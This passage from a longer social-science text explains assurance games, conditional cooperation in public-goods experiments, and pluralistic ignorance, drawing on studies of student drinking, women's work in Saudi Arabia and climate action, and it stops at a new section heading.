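Which game people are in can also depend on what they can see. Someone may want to carry a weapon only if others do, which makes disarmament an assurance game as long as weapons are visible. When people can conceal them, Schelling suspects that the game often becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since a hidden weapon gives its owner an advantage over people who trust him. Reliable checks for weapons could then help even if a ban were impossible.

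A rule can change how much people like the conduct it requires. Schelling mentions boys who wouldn't rent a tuxedo for a school dance on their own initiative but liked the idea of having to wear one. Their refusal to rent one is poor evidence of how they would feel under the rule.

### Choice, preference and welfare

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argues that economists infer far more from people's choices than choices can reveal. The theory of revealed preference defines a person's utility as a number that represents the preferences inferred from his choices, so anyone who chooses consistently will appear to be maximizing his own utility, whether he is an egoist or "a raving altruist". Sen thinks this approach assumes too little, since people's preferences can be known from things other than their choices, and too much, since a choice may be a compromise between personal welfare and other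 considerations.

A single ranking is enough to explain the gap between a household's stove and its vote. The household prefers a clean town to a smoky one, and prefers having its own stove to having none. But choices show only part of that ranking. Each player in the two-person table chooses between rows, never between columns, so his choices can't reveal that he wants the other player to cooperate.

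It is harder to tell which game people are in when they choose against their own ranking. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, considers prisoners who both stay silent on principle, although each would do better by confessing. An observer would conclude that they had the preferences of an assurance game, but they would only be acting as if they did. By their real preferences, both would be better off than if both had confessed. With the numbers above, two players who trust each other and treat the prisoner's dilemma as if the 3 and the 4 were swapped get 3 each instead of 2.

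This led Sen to the idea that people can rank whole sets of preferences. *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (Sen 1974) compares the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, those of an assurance game, and those of someone who cooperates whatever others do, and suggests that a morality could order these sets from better to worse. A meat eater who wishes he liked vegetables more has a ranking of this kind. A voter may have one too if he supports a ban on stoves because he would like to be, and live among, people who didn't need the ban.

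*Rational Fools* separates sympathy from commitment. A person who acts out of sympathy feels better when someone else does better, so helping still serves his own welfare. Someone who acts out of commitment does what he thinks right even if it leaves him worse off. Amartya Sen concluded that a single preference ranking can't represent a person's welfare, his idea of what he should do and his actual choices all at once.

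Game theorists' standard reply is that the payoffs in a game should include everything a person cares about, so a prisoner who stays silent on principle was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose guilt about exploiting a cooperator takes 2 off the 4 a player gets for defecting alone. He now gets 3 for cooperating with a cooperator and 2 for defecting against one, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which he cooperates if the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. On this view, the payoffs are the analyst's summary of what a person would choose, and *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* states that it doesn't matter whether they exist in the person's brain.

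The reply works as a way of accounting for choices, but it makes the payoffs harder to measure. An analyst can estimate the smoke and the heating costs but not how much guilt each household feels, so the material stakes alone can't reveal which game the town is in. Schelling mentions the reply in a footnote and observes that payoffs covering "all things considered" include things of a different character from those his curves represent. The reply also doesn't answer Sen's point about welfare. If a household gives up its stove out of duty while everyone else keeps burning wood, its full payoffs will count that as the choice it prefers. The household is still colder or poorer by 199.99, and a planner who took its choice as a sign that it was content would see no reason to share the burden more fairly.

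Hammond examines how far changes of this kind could turn an isolation paradox into an assurance game. One way is to change the payoffs, for instance by adding the "warm glow" that some people get from contributing. In the town, this glow would have to be worth more than 199.99 to a household. People might also value helping to sustain a rule, but in a large population one person's conformity hardly affects it.

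Hammond's other route is through beliefs. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky used the term "quasi-magical thinking" for acting as if one's own choice influenced an outcome without really believing that it does. Suppose a household acts as if 60 percent of the town would give up their stoves if it did, but only 20 percent if it didn't. Giving up the stove then seems worth about 600 − 200, or 400, and keeping it only 200, so the household gives it up. In this town, any imagined difference of more than 20 percentage points would be enough. Hammond admits that this reasoning involves a self-deception that should make economists uncomfortable. It also complicates the diagnosis, since a household that gives up its stove for this reason might go back to using it if someone explained the arithmetic.

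### The prisoner's dilemma as the default

Game theorists have usually modeled the provision of public goods as a many-person prisoner's dilemma. Taylor, in *The Possibility of Cooperation*, doubts that this is the right place to start and argues that many public goods present people with an assurance game or a game of Chicken.

Swapping the payoffs 1 and 2 in the prisoner's dilemma produces Chicken. Suppose two farmers share a drainage ditch, and both fields flood if neither clears it. Each farmer would rather the other did the work (4) than share it (3), but would rather clear the ditch alone (2) than let his field flood (1). If the other farmer clears the ditch with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 2 + *p* for cooperating and 1 + 3*p* for defecting, so a farmer does better to cooperate only when *p* is below one half. A campaign that persuades people that everyone else is doing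 their part would therefore reduce cooperation.

Taylor's other reason is that people often face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma every year and count next year's payoff at 90 percent of this year's. Each decides either never to cooperate or to cooperate at first and then copy what the other did the year before. Two copiers each get 3 every year, worth 30 in total. Someone who never cooperates with a copier gets 4 once and 2 from then on, a total of 22, while the copier gets 19. Two people who never cooperate get 20 each. Each player therefore does best by matching the other's strategy, which makes the repeated game an assurance game. Copying is the better choice if the chance that the other player is a copier is greater than one in nine. If people counted next year's payoff at less than half of this year's, the repeated game would still be a prisoner's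 dilemma.

The argument applies only when people can see what others did and respond to it, and real people have more strategies than these two. In a town of 100,000, nobody will start burning wood again because one other household did, so the prisoner's dilemma is still a good model there. Ten households around a courtyard can see each other's chimneys, and one that keeps burning wood may just be waiting for the other nine to stop.

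## Measuring how cooperation depends on what others do

To learn whether someone would keep a rule if others did, a researcher could arrange for the others to keep it and watch what that person does. In a town full of stoves, that would take years. Economists can do it in about ninety minutes with a game played for money. Because they set the payoffs, they know which game people are playing, at least as far as money is concerned.

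In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens, which they later exchange for cash, and decide how many to put into a common project. For every token in the project, each of the four gets 0.4 tokens, whoever put it there. A player who gives *g* when the whole group gives *G* therefore earns

20 − *g* + 0.4*G*

If all four give everything, *G* is 80 and each earns 32. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If three give everything and the fourth is a free rider, who contributes nothing but benefits from what the others contribute, the free rider earns 44 and the other three earn 24 each. Someone who gives everything when the others give nothing earns 8.

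Each token contributed costs the giver 0.6, whatever the others do, and brings the group 1.6. In the notation used for the smoky town, *r* is 1.6 and *N* is 4, so the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

### Twenty-one answers from each player

Someone who gives 8 tokens may be moderately generous, or may be matching the 8 they expect from everyone else. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, told these apart with a version of the "strategy method", in which players commit in advance to a response to everything the others might do. It works in five steps:

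1. Participants read the rules and answer ten practice questions about the payoffs.
2. Without knowing what the others do, each participant decides how many of the 20 tokens to give. This is the unconditional contribution.
3. Each participant fills in a contribution table with 21 rows, one for every average the other three might give, from 0 to 20. In each row they enter what they would give in that case.
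4. A participant throws a four-sided die, which picks one member of each group. For that member the table counts, and for the other three the unconditional contribution counts.
5. The computer averages the three unconditional contributions, finds the matching row in the fourth member's table, and pays everyone by the formula.

Suppose three members give 4, 6 and 8 tokens. The average is 6, and the fourth member has entered 5 in the row for 6, so they give 5. The project then holds 23 tokens, and the fourth member earns 20 − 5 + 9.2, or 24.2.

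Because of the die, any row might cost the participant money, so a selfish player has a reason to enter zero in all 21. Participants also played only once and anonymously, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. This rules out Taylor's repeated-game reasons for copying others.

The 2001 experiment had 44 participants, all students in Zurich and none of them in economics. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used the same method with 140 more. The shares were similar:

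| Type | Entries in the table | Fischbacher and colleagues, 44 people | Fischbacher and Gächter, 140 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Rise with the others' average | 50% | 55% |
| Free rider | Zero in every row | 30% | 23% |
| Hump-shaped | Rise up to a point, then fall | 14% | 12% |
| Other | No pattern that fits the rest | 7% | 10% |

Most conditional cooperators would give more if others did, but a little less than the others. Only 4 of the 22 in the first experiment entered exactly the others' average in every row, and only 11.9 percent of all entries by conditional cooperators were above that average.

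Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Because researchers had not always sorted people by the same criteria, they refined the definitions and applied them to all the data. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed amount above the minimum regardless of what others did. The last finding counts against simple theories that people give out of altruism or for the pleasure of giving. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that these theories predict a person will contribute the same amount however much others contribute.

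The shares of different cooperation types may vary between countries. A 2009 study by Herrmann and Thöni, listed in the replication database FORRT under *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, found about as many conditional cooperators in Russia as in Switzerland but a different mix of the other types.

### Why contributions decline

When people play the game repeatedly, they usually start by giving a fair amount and then give less and less. To find out why, Fischbacher and Gächter had 140 participants fill in a table and also play ten ordinary rounds, in groups reshuffled at random each round. Before learning the result of each round, participants guessed what the other three would give on average, and earned a small bonus for a good guess. If participants followed their tables, someone who expected 6 and had entered 5 in the row for 6 would give 5.

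Contributions fell in all six sessions, and so did the guesses. That left two possible causes. People might have grown more pessimistic of their own accord and cut their contributions to fit, or they might have kept giving less than they expected of others. To separate the two, the researchers first estimated how people formed their expectations:

new guess = 0.415 × what the others gave last round + 0.569 × previous guess + 0.118

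The two weights add up to almost 1, so people who see what they expected hardly change their guess. The researchers then simulated players who updated their guesses in this way and gave exactly what they guessed others would give. These players kept giving about 8 tokens, the first-round average, for all ten rounds. When the simulated players instead gave what the participants' own tables and guesses implied, contributions fell, closely matching the real decline.

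The researchers concluded that contributions decline because most people only partly match what others give, and that free riders only speed up the decline. The average contribution table supports this conclusion. It comes to 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token of the others' average contribution, including the free riders' zeros. The other 77 percent would give about 1.24 tokens plus 0.55 per token on average, so contributions in a group of such people would still fall from 8 tokens toward about 2.8.

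In a hypothetical group of four, three players each give 80 percent of what they expect the others to give on average, and the fourth gives nothing. Everyone expects the others to give what they gave in the last round. In the first round the three expect an average of 10, so each gives 8. Each then sees the others give 8, 8 and 0, an average of 5.3, and gives 4.3 in the second round. After seeing gifts of 4.3, 4.3 and 0, each gives 2.3 in the third. The table compares this group with two others that begin with the same expectation and shows what each giver contributes.

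| Round | Three 80% givers and a free rider | Four 80% givers | Three exact matchers and a free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Someone who saw only the fifth round would think all four people were selfish, although three of them would give 16 tokens if they expected 20 from everyone else. Real groups take longer to reach this point because people revise their expectations slowly. Under the estimated formula, the three givers would expect about 8 tokens in the second round instead of 5.3, and would give 6.4. The last column also shows that one free rider among exact matchers is enough to start a decline, so free riders can do more than speed one up.

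In this example, reassurance can close a collective action gap among people who match what they expect others to give, but not for long among people who give less. Four exact matchers who expect 20 from each other will go on giving 20, just as players in an assurance game would. Four 80 percent givers who expect 20 will give 16, then 12.8, then 10.2. A campaign to raise their expectations would have to be repeated every few rounds, and they would have less reason to believe it each time. Based on the average table, a participant certain that the other three would give everything would give only about 9.5 tokens. Some people who say they would cooperate if others did therefore still need a rule to hold them to it. Fischbacher and Gächter likewise conclude that sustaining cooperation takes something more, such as punishment, rewards or communication, though they did not ask whether players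 would vote for penalties on themselves.

### Are conditional cooperators confused?

A rising table may reflect a mistake rather than a preference. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, had people play the game with computers. Computers don't benefit from money, so a participant who understood the payoffs and cared only about other people's welfare would enter zero in every row. Yet participants divided into the same types as they do when they play with people. Burton-Chellew and colleagues proposed that people differ in how well they understand how to earn the most, and that misunderstanding can look like fairness. For example, a player might think that investing is profitable when others invest too, as it is in many real ventures but not in this game.

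Judging a gap between the rules people endorse and what they do requires knowing why they cooperate. A household that would give up its stove because it wants to do its share will keep doing so once it trusts the others, but one that mistakenly thinks it benefits from giving up its stove when others do will stop as soon as it realizes the mistake.

The two accounts also explain the decline in contributions differently. Players in repeated games usually learn both what the others gave and what they themselves earned, so a player may give less because the others' contributions were disappointing or because they now understand the payoffs. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 Swiss participants and concluded that learning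 mattered more.

A detail in the 2001 data also supports this. The 13 free riders, who had entered zero in all 21 rows, still made unconditional contributions averaging 2 tokens. Fischbacher and colleagues mention that a selfish player might contribute something to draw a response from a conditional cooperator. But if the fourth member exactly matches the other three members' average, an extra token from one of them raises the fourth member's contribution by only a third of a token, so the player who contributed it gets back about 0.53 tokens. Some of these free riders probably hadn't worked out that they would lose money this way.

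On the other side, Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, reran the experiment with a quiz that participants had to pass before continuing. By the researchers' measure, only 2.5 percent of participants in one experiment and 4 percent in the other then misunderstood the game. Critics replied that the measure was too easy. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player who wants to earn the most should give when the others have put in 30 units. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the amount such a player should give depends on what the others give. Someone who understands the game should get both questions right, but Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74 percent of participants in the second experiment got the older question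 wrong after passing the quiz. Some may have believed that their own choice could influence the others' choices in the same round. The older question may also have tripped up people who understood the game, since what a player *earns* does depend on the others.

Strømland and colleagues add that contributions in the new experiment still rose with the others' contributions when the others were computers. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between people's types and their answers to the older question, but with 72 people they could easily have missed one. In a much larger study, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) asked 2,042 people a question similar to the easier one. About 40 percent got it wrong despite having passed a quiz, and the mix of types depended substantially on whether people had understood. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that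 confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, also object that without a comparison group that got fewer practice questions, Wang and colleagues can't credit their low figures to better instructions. Wang and colleagues replied that researchers should minimize confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation, which is sound advice but doesn't settle how much of the earlier data confusion explains.

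Other tests support the view that conditional cooperation reflects real preferences. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's. If most conditional cooperators were just confused, many more participants should then have filled their contribution tables with zeros. The information had no statistically significant effect on the tables, or on contributions and beliefs in repeated play.

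Half of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions began with the ten rounds of play and half with the table, so some participants had plenty of time to learn the payoffs before they filled in the table. The two groups' tables barely differed. There were 18 free riders among the experienced participants and 14 among the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Fischbacher and Gächter also cite an experiment by James Andreoni (1988) in which cooperation resumed when the game restarted, although people who had learned to free ride should have continued to do so.

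The games with computers remain the hardest result to explain for researchers who think people match others because they prefer to. People who match others in daily life may match machines out of habit, rather than because they misunderstand the payoffs or care about anyone in the game. Overall, some people clearly do prefer to match others, but the 50 to 55 percent in the table probably overstates how many.

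Simpler games should leave less room for confusion. *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation* (Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia, 2026) used a prisoner's dilemma with two options. Both players earn 15 euros if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, and a lone defector earns 19 while the other gets nothing. Participants stated what they would do if the other player had cooperated and if the other had defected. Someone who cooperates with a cooperator picks 15 euros over 19, which is hard to do by mistake. However, the study wasn't designed to test for confusion, and no one played against a computer.

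### How well types predict what people do

Even within a single session, a person's table only moderately predicts their behavior. Fischbacher and Gächter found a correlation of 0.40 between the average contribution in people's tables and the average they gave over the ten rounds. Based on their tables, 23 percent of participants were free riders, but only 14 percent gave nothing in all ten rounds. People generally cooperated more in play than their tables implied, especially in the early rounds, possibly in the hope of encouraging others.

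People's types carry over moderately well from a questionnaire to a game played for real money. The 259 students in the 2026 study answered the same kind of questions about an imaginary game, with a different story and different sums, at least a week before their paid game. More than 70 percent fell into the same type both times, though some conditional cooperators on the questionnaire became free riders once money was at stake. No other survey measure identified conditional cooperators as well, and general questions about reciprocity had little or no predictive power. This is encouraging for the sixth question that a survey about self-driving cars would need, whether someone would choose a car that minimized deaths if every other car already did. It also suggests that describing the particular situation works better than asking people how cooperative they are.

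Types are less stable when the payoffs change. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports that most second movers changed their strategy from one game to another. They cooperated conditionally more often when they had less to gain by defecting and when defecting would have hurt the first mover more. "Conditional cooperator" therefore describes how a person behaves under particular payoffs. The share of people in each type holds up across replications better than individual types hold up across games, so the method is more useful for estimating how much of a population would respond to others than for labeling individuals.

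There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2004) told students at the University of Zurich that either a high or a low share of their fellow students had given to two university funds, and students were more inclined to give when they heard the higher figure. Devesh Rustagi and colleagues (2010) ran conditional cooperation games with members of groups that manage forests in Ethiopia and found that groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition. This is the closest link between behavior in experimental games and real outcomes, but good management may also teach people to cooperate conditionally. Neither study shows that people would respond the same way to their colleagues' use of AI tools, for example, where adoption also brings private benefits.

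It is also easier to cooperate in the laboratory. A contributor there gets back 40 percent of every token given, while a household that gives up its stove gets back 0.01 for a cost of 200, or 0.005 percent. When the other three players give everything, matching them costs a player 12 tokens, which was 4.20 Swiss francs at the 2010 exchange rate. How much these differences matter is uncertain, because *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that people gave no more when the return on contributions was higher. Another difference is that the players are always told what the others give on average, while a household in the town can't see what the average household does.

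### Errors to avoid when running the method

- Inferring types from ordinary contributions. In 2001 the conditional cooperators gave 8.4 tokens on average in the unconditional decision and the hump-shaped group gave 9.0, so nobody could have told them apart by those figures. In late rounds of a repeated game, even free riders are hard to pick out.
- Treating a passed quiz, or participants' own word, as proof of understanding. Only 2.8 percent of participants in *Increasing benefits* said they had not fully understood the task, far below the 40 percent who failed Fosgaard and colleagues' question. It is better to test understanding again after the quiz, in different words, and to report the types with and without the people who fail.
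- Leaving out the computers. A group that plays against machines shows how much of the rise in the tables has nothing to do with the other players' welfare. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) warns that the tables alone can't separate the two.
- Choosing the definitions of the types after seeing the tables. A researcher can move people between types by changing how steadily an entry has to rise, so the rule should come first, and the people who fit no type should stay in the results.
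- Asking for more than the decision requires. The table has 21 rows, while the prisoner's dilemma needs three answers. As *Conditional cooperation* (2023) notes, the shorter version may save time and mental effort. It can't show whether someone matches others fully or at 80 percent, though, and on that depends whether reassurance would last.
- Using only laboratory payoffs when the question is about a real rule. A researcher studying the stove ban should at least vary the cost of cooperating and the return on it, and see how many conditional cooperators are left as the game comes to resemble the town.

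## Checking whether people misjudge each other's views

Outside the laboratory, people often have to guess what others think of a practice, and those guesses alone can keep the practice going. A student who dislikes heavy drinking may drink at a party anyway because everyone else seems comfortable with it. The others see that student drinking and assume the student is comfortable too. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and each person who hides their discomfort reinforces it.

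Suppose a husband would gain 100 if his wife took a job outside the home. He would lose 300 if all his neighbors disapproved, and proportionally less if fewer did. If he thinks 37 percent disapprove, he expects to lose 111 and opposes the job. If he learns that only 13 percent do, he expects to lose 39 and supports it. Correcting his belief is enough to change what he does, but it wouldn't be enough in a social dilemma. A household in the smoky town that learned every neighbor wants clean air would still lose 199.99 by giving up its stove alone.

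### The procedure

1. Ask people for their own opinion in a way that nobody can trace to them.
2. Ask them to guess how many others in a particular group gave the same answer, and pay for accurate guesses.
3. Compare the guesses with the true share.
4. Tell a random half of the participants the true share.
5. Offer everyone the same real choice, and find out months later what each half has done.

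The first three steps measure the gap, and the last two test whether it affects conduct. The random split matters because people tend to assume that others are like them (the false consensus effect), so those who guess that support is high may act differently simply because they support the practice themselves.

### Students and alcohol

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) carried out the best-known study, with Princeton undergraduates. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a set of human experiments rebuilt for AI agents to simulate, describes three of the study's four parts. In the first, 132 students rated their own comfort with drinking on campus and the average student's on an 11-point scale. In the second, 242 students also rated their friends' comfort, and the researchers varied whether they rated themselves or others first. Students typically rated themselves as less comfortable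 than the average student. If the samples were typical of the campus, students overestimated how comfortable the average student was.

Prentice and Miller also followed students over a semester. The men's attitudes moved toward the norm they wrongly perceived, while the women's did not. A misperception can partly come true, so a researcher who measures the gap later may find it smaller because some people have come to like what they once put up with. In the last study, 94 students gave their views on a campus ban on beer kegs. Those who thought their view was further from the average were less inclined to act on it and felt more alienated from the university.

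None of this shows that correcting the belief would change anyone's drinking. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tested that by randomly assigning new students to discuss either pluralistic ignorance or responsible decision-making. Four to six months later, the students who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less. Larger campaigns have achieved less, and the review *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* describes the effects of social norm interventions on drinking and smoking as small. Many of these campaigns correct beliefs about how much others drink rather than how much they approve of drinking. The Daily Princetonian's *students overestimate alcohol abuse* (2005) describes a survey of more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges, which found that most overestimated how much their peers drank.

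### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, carried out the whole procedure. In 2017 they recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of 30 from the same area. The men answered on their phones without giving their names. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29 in the room.

Of the men surveyed, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63 percent of their session agreed, and 72 percent of them guessed too low, even though the most accurate guesser in each session won a 20-dollar gift card. The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true share for their session. At the end, every man chose between a 5-dollar gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service.

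| | Not told the true share | Told the true share |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up for the service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Signed up, among men who had not guessed too high | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| Signed up, among men who had guessed too high | 30.9% | 28.2% |
| Three to five months later: wife had applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

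The information worked mainly on men who had underestimated support, as we would expect if misperception was holding them back. However, the sample was too small to be sure that these men responded differently from the others. The last difference in the table could easily be due to chance.

Only about 8 percent of the men had a wife working outside the home, and the researchers told them about other men's opinions, not about any change in what those men did. Some of them still acted, which suggests that they had feared disapproval rather than been waiting for others to act, as in an assurance game.

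In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making survey calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. Before they chose, the company told a random group of them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Among the women who weren't told this, 18 percent chose the mall job and 15 percent turned up for it, according to the company's records. The information raised these shares by 15 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

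*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns when the questions were about how women's work affects the family. Someone can think women should be allowed to work and still doubt that it is good for children. The 87 percent therefore probably overstates how many men wanted their own wives to take a job. Even among the informed men, 68 percent still chose the gift card.

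### Climate change

The Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022, is the largest measurement of this kind. Interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 others in their country would. Overall, 69 percent said they would, but the average guess was 43, and it was too low in every country. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found a similar misperception among 6,119 Americans.

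In the global survey, people whose guess was one percentage point higher were 0.46 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute. If the guess caused the answer, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. But the same correlation would appear if willing people assumed that others were like them, so it can't replace an experiment.

Experiments that correct these misjudgments have had disappointing results. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries. Participants underestimated the share of their fellow citizens who believed humans were at least partly responsible for climate change, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the participants the real figure from a poll in their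 country. This had practically no effect on their willingness to change how they lived or their support for government action. Their willingness to express their opinion rose slightly, but the effect was so small that it may have been zero.

A failed correction could mean that participants didn't believe the figure. Geiger and colleagues checked this with 219 more people in Brazil, and the message raised their guesses by about 11 points. It seems to have changed what people believed about others without changing much else. One reason may be that the message described what others believed about the climate, not what they were prepared to do. The researchers also note that earlier, more successful experiments often used invented figures, which tended to be more optimistic. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* describes a study of German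 data in which accurate information again corrected perceptions but had no meaningful effect on people's own beliefs or intentions.

Kevin Tiede and colleagues measured donations as well as intentions in *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance*, which reports five experiments with 5,081 participants in Germany and the United States. They registered their methods in advance. Milligan (2026) gives the main figures in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*. In the first experiment, 37 percent of participants said they would give 1 percent of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4 percent did so when they had the chance. Participants were nearly right about how many others were willing, guessing about 34 percent, but they greatly overestimated how many had donated, guessing 23 percent.

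In two further experiments, the researchers told some participants that 68 percent of people were willing to contribute, told others that 4 percent had actually donated, and told the rest nothing. Participants who heard the higher figure said they were more willing to donate, but the three groups did not clearly differ in what they gave. In the University of Erfurt's announcement, Tiede concludes that practical obstacles and a lack of knowledge about effective measures may matter more than misperceptions.

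### Three faults in the evidence

The first fault is that people may adjust even their private answers toward what sounds good. Bursztyn and colleagues checked for this in their national Saudi survey with a "list experiment", which hides each person's answer by asking only how many opinions on a list they agree with. Suppose one group sees three unrelated opinions and agrees with 1.5 of them on average, while another sees the same three plus the sensitive one and agrees with 2.3. About 80 percent of the second group must hold the sensitive opinion. In the Saudi survey, this method gave 80 percent support, against 82 percent when the researchers asked directly. The climate answers are more doubtful, given how few of the people who said they would donate did so.

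The second fault can create a gap out of nothing. People who are unsure of a percentage tend to guess somewhere near the middle, so they underestimate large shares and overestimate small ones. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* argues that this general habit can explain both kinds of error about climate action. In the simplest version,

guess = *w* × what the person has observed + (1 − *w*) × what the person assumed beforehand

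If *w* is one half, the person has observed the true share, and their prior assumption is 50 percent, they will guess 68.5 percent when the true share is 87 percent and 27 percent when it is 4 percent. These guesses are close to the 63 percent in Riyadh and the 23 percent for donations, so a gap of about 20 points can arise even if nobody is hiding an opinion.

But a pull toward 50 percent can't explain guesses below 50 when the truth is above it. The global climate guess was 43 percent when the truth was 69. In Riyadh, three to five months after the experiment, uninformed men guessed that about 44 percent of people in their neighborhood would support women working outside the home. People may start from an assumption well below half because they see few others acting. *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?* (2026) models guesses with a starting assumption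 that can vary in this way. *The Illusion of Disapproval*, a study of attitudes toward tattooed teachers, adds that beliefs about a norm can outlast a change in private opinion because public behavior and institutions keep supporting them.

A researcher can estimate how far guesses drift toward the middle by also asking for guesses about an opinion that is about as common as the one being studied but that nobody would be ashamed of. If people misjudge both by the same amount, fear of disapproval probably didn't cause the error. The error may still matter, though, because people can act on a wrong estimate whatever its source.

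The third problem is that information has weaker effects on later and more demanding behavior. In Riyadh it raised job applications by about 10 percentage points, interviews by 5 and employment by 2. Months later, informed men still gave higher estimates of their neighbors' support, but their average estimate was only 57 percent. The later outcomes came from husbands' own reports, which are weaker evidence than attendance records like the survey company's, and the researchers lost 24 percent of the original sample.

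### Hidden opinions and sudden change

The economist Timur Kuran (1995) used the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's preferences in public because of social pressure. It often causes pluralistic ignorance, since listeners take the public statements at face value. But people can also falsify their preferences while knowing that their neighbors are doing the same.

In Kuran's account, people differ in how much open dissent they need to see before they join in. Suppose all 100 residents of a village privately dislike a custom. Five will say so whatever anyone else does. Ten more will speak once 5 have spoken, another 20 once 15 have, and the remaining 65 once 35 have. Everyone ends up speaking out. If one of the first five instead waits until five others have spoken, only four people ever speak out. Private opinion is the same in both cases, but an observer who counted public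 statements would report 100 percent opposition in the first and 4 percent in the second.

A custom or a government that rests on hidden opinions can therefore look solid for years and then collapse after a small change. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes such norms as persistent and fragile. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the late Soviet regime, which many citizens opposed while believing that others supported it, and white Americans in 1968, most of whom greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

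Telling each villager in private that everyone dislikes the custom may not be enough, because someone who fears being the only visible dissenter will still wait for others to act. This makes the village an assurance game. A public announcement can do more, because each person then knows that the others have heard it too. People who fear punishment by the state may also lie to the pollster, in which case steps 1 to 3 will find no gap.

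### Reading the results

| What to measure | Misperception | Social dilemma | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses about others' approval | Too low, by more than for a harmless opinion | Roughly right | Too low, by more than for a harmless opinion |
| Conduct after people learn the true share, with no new rule | Changes and stays changed, mainly among those who had guessed too low | Doesn't change, though their guesses do | Changes partly, or for a while |
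| Support for a binding rule | Falls, because people no longer need one | Stays high | Stays high or rises |

The middle row matters most, but before interpreting it, a researcher should ask people to guess others' views again. If their guesses haven't changed, unchanged behavior isn't evidence about why they act as they do. If their guesses have changed but their behavior hasn't, they may be in a social dilemma or may never have meant their original answer, and only a test of sincerity can distinguish the two. Partial change would also be expected from conditional cooperators who give somewhat less than they expect others to give.

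The Riyadh results mostly fit the first column. The climate results fit the second column for conduct, even though people misjudge each other, because one household giving up 1 percent of its income barely affects the climate. The climate results don't show that everyone who said yes was sincere.

Misperception can still matter in a social dilemma by keeping people from asking for a rule. Suppose 80 percent of the smoky town would vote for a ban on stoves, but most residents think only 30 percent would, so nobody calls a ballot. Learning the true figure wouldn't make anyone stop using a stove, but it might lead residents to call the ballot. Officials can make the same mistake. Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public support for climate action, Oxford research finds* reports that people attending the UN Environment Assembly underestimated global support about as much as the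 general public did. A belief-correction experiment on a social dilemma should therefore record whether people sign a petition or vote for the rule, as well as whether they change their own conduct.

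## Testing whether support for a rule is sincere

When people learn that most others share their view and still change nothing, one explanation is that they never meant what they said. Endorsing a rule is usually cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by saying it, so it may not reflect what the speaker would accept at a personal loss. A household in the smoky town loses 200 by giving up its stove and nothing by telling an interviewer that it wants a ban. Its decision about the stove is plausibly better evidence of its views than its answer to the interviewer.

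In this section, a sincere supporter of a rule is someone who would choose it, including the burden it places on them, if the choice were theirs alone. This is a narrower standard than holding the value behind the rule. Someone can honestly care about clean air and still reject a pollution ban because of the burden it would place on them.

### Generous answers and private coin tosses

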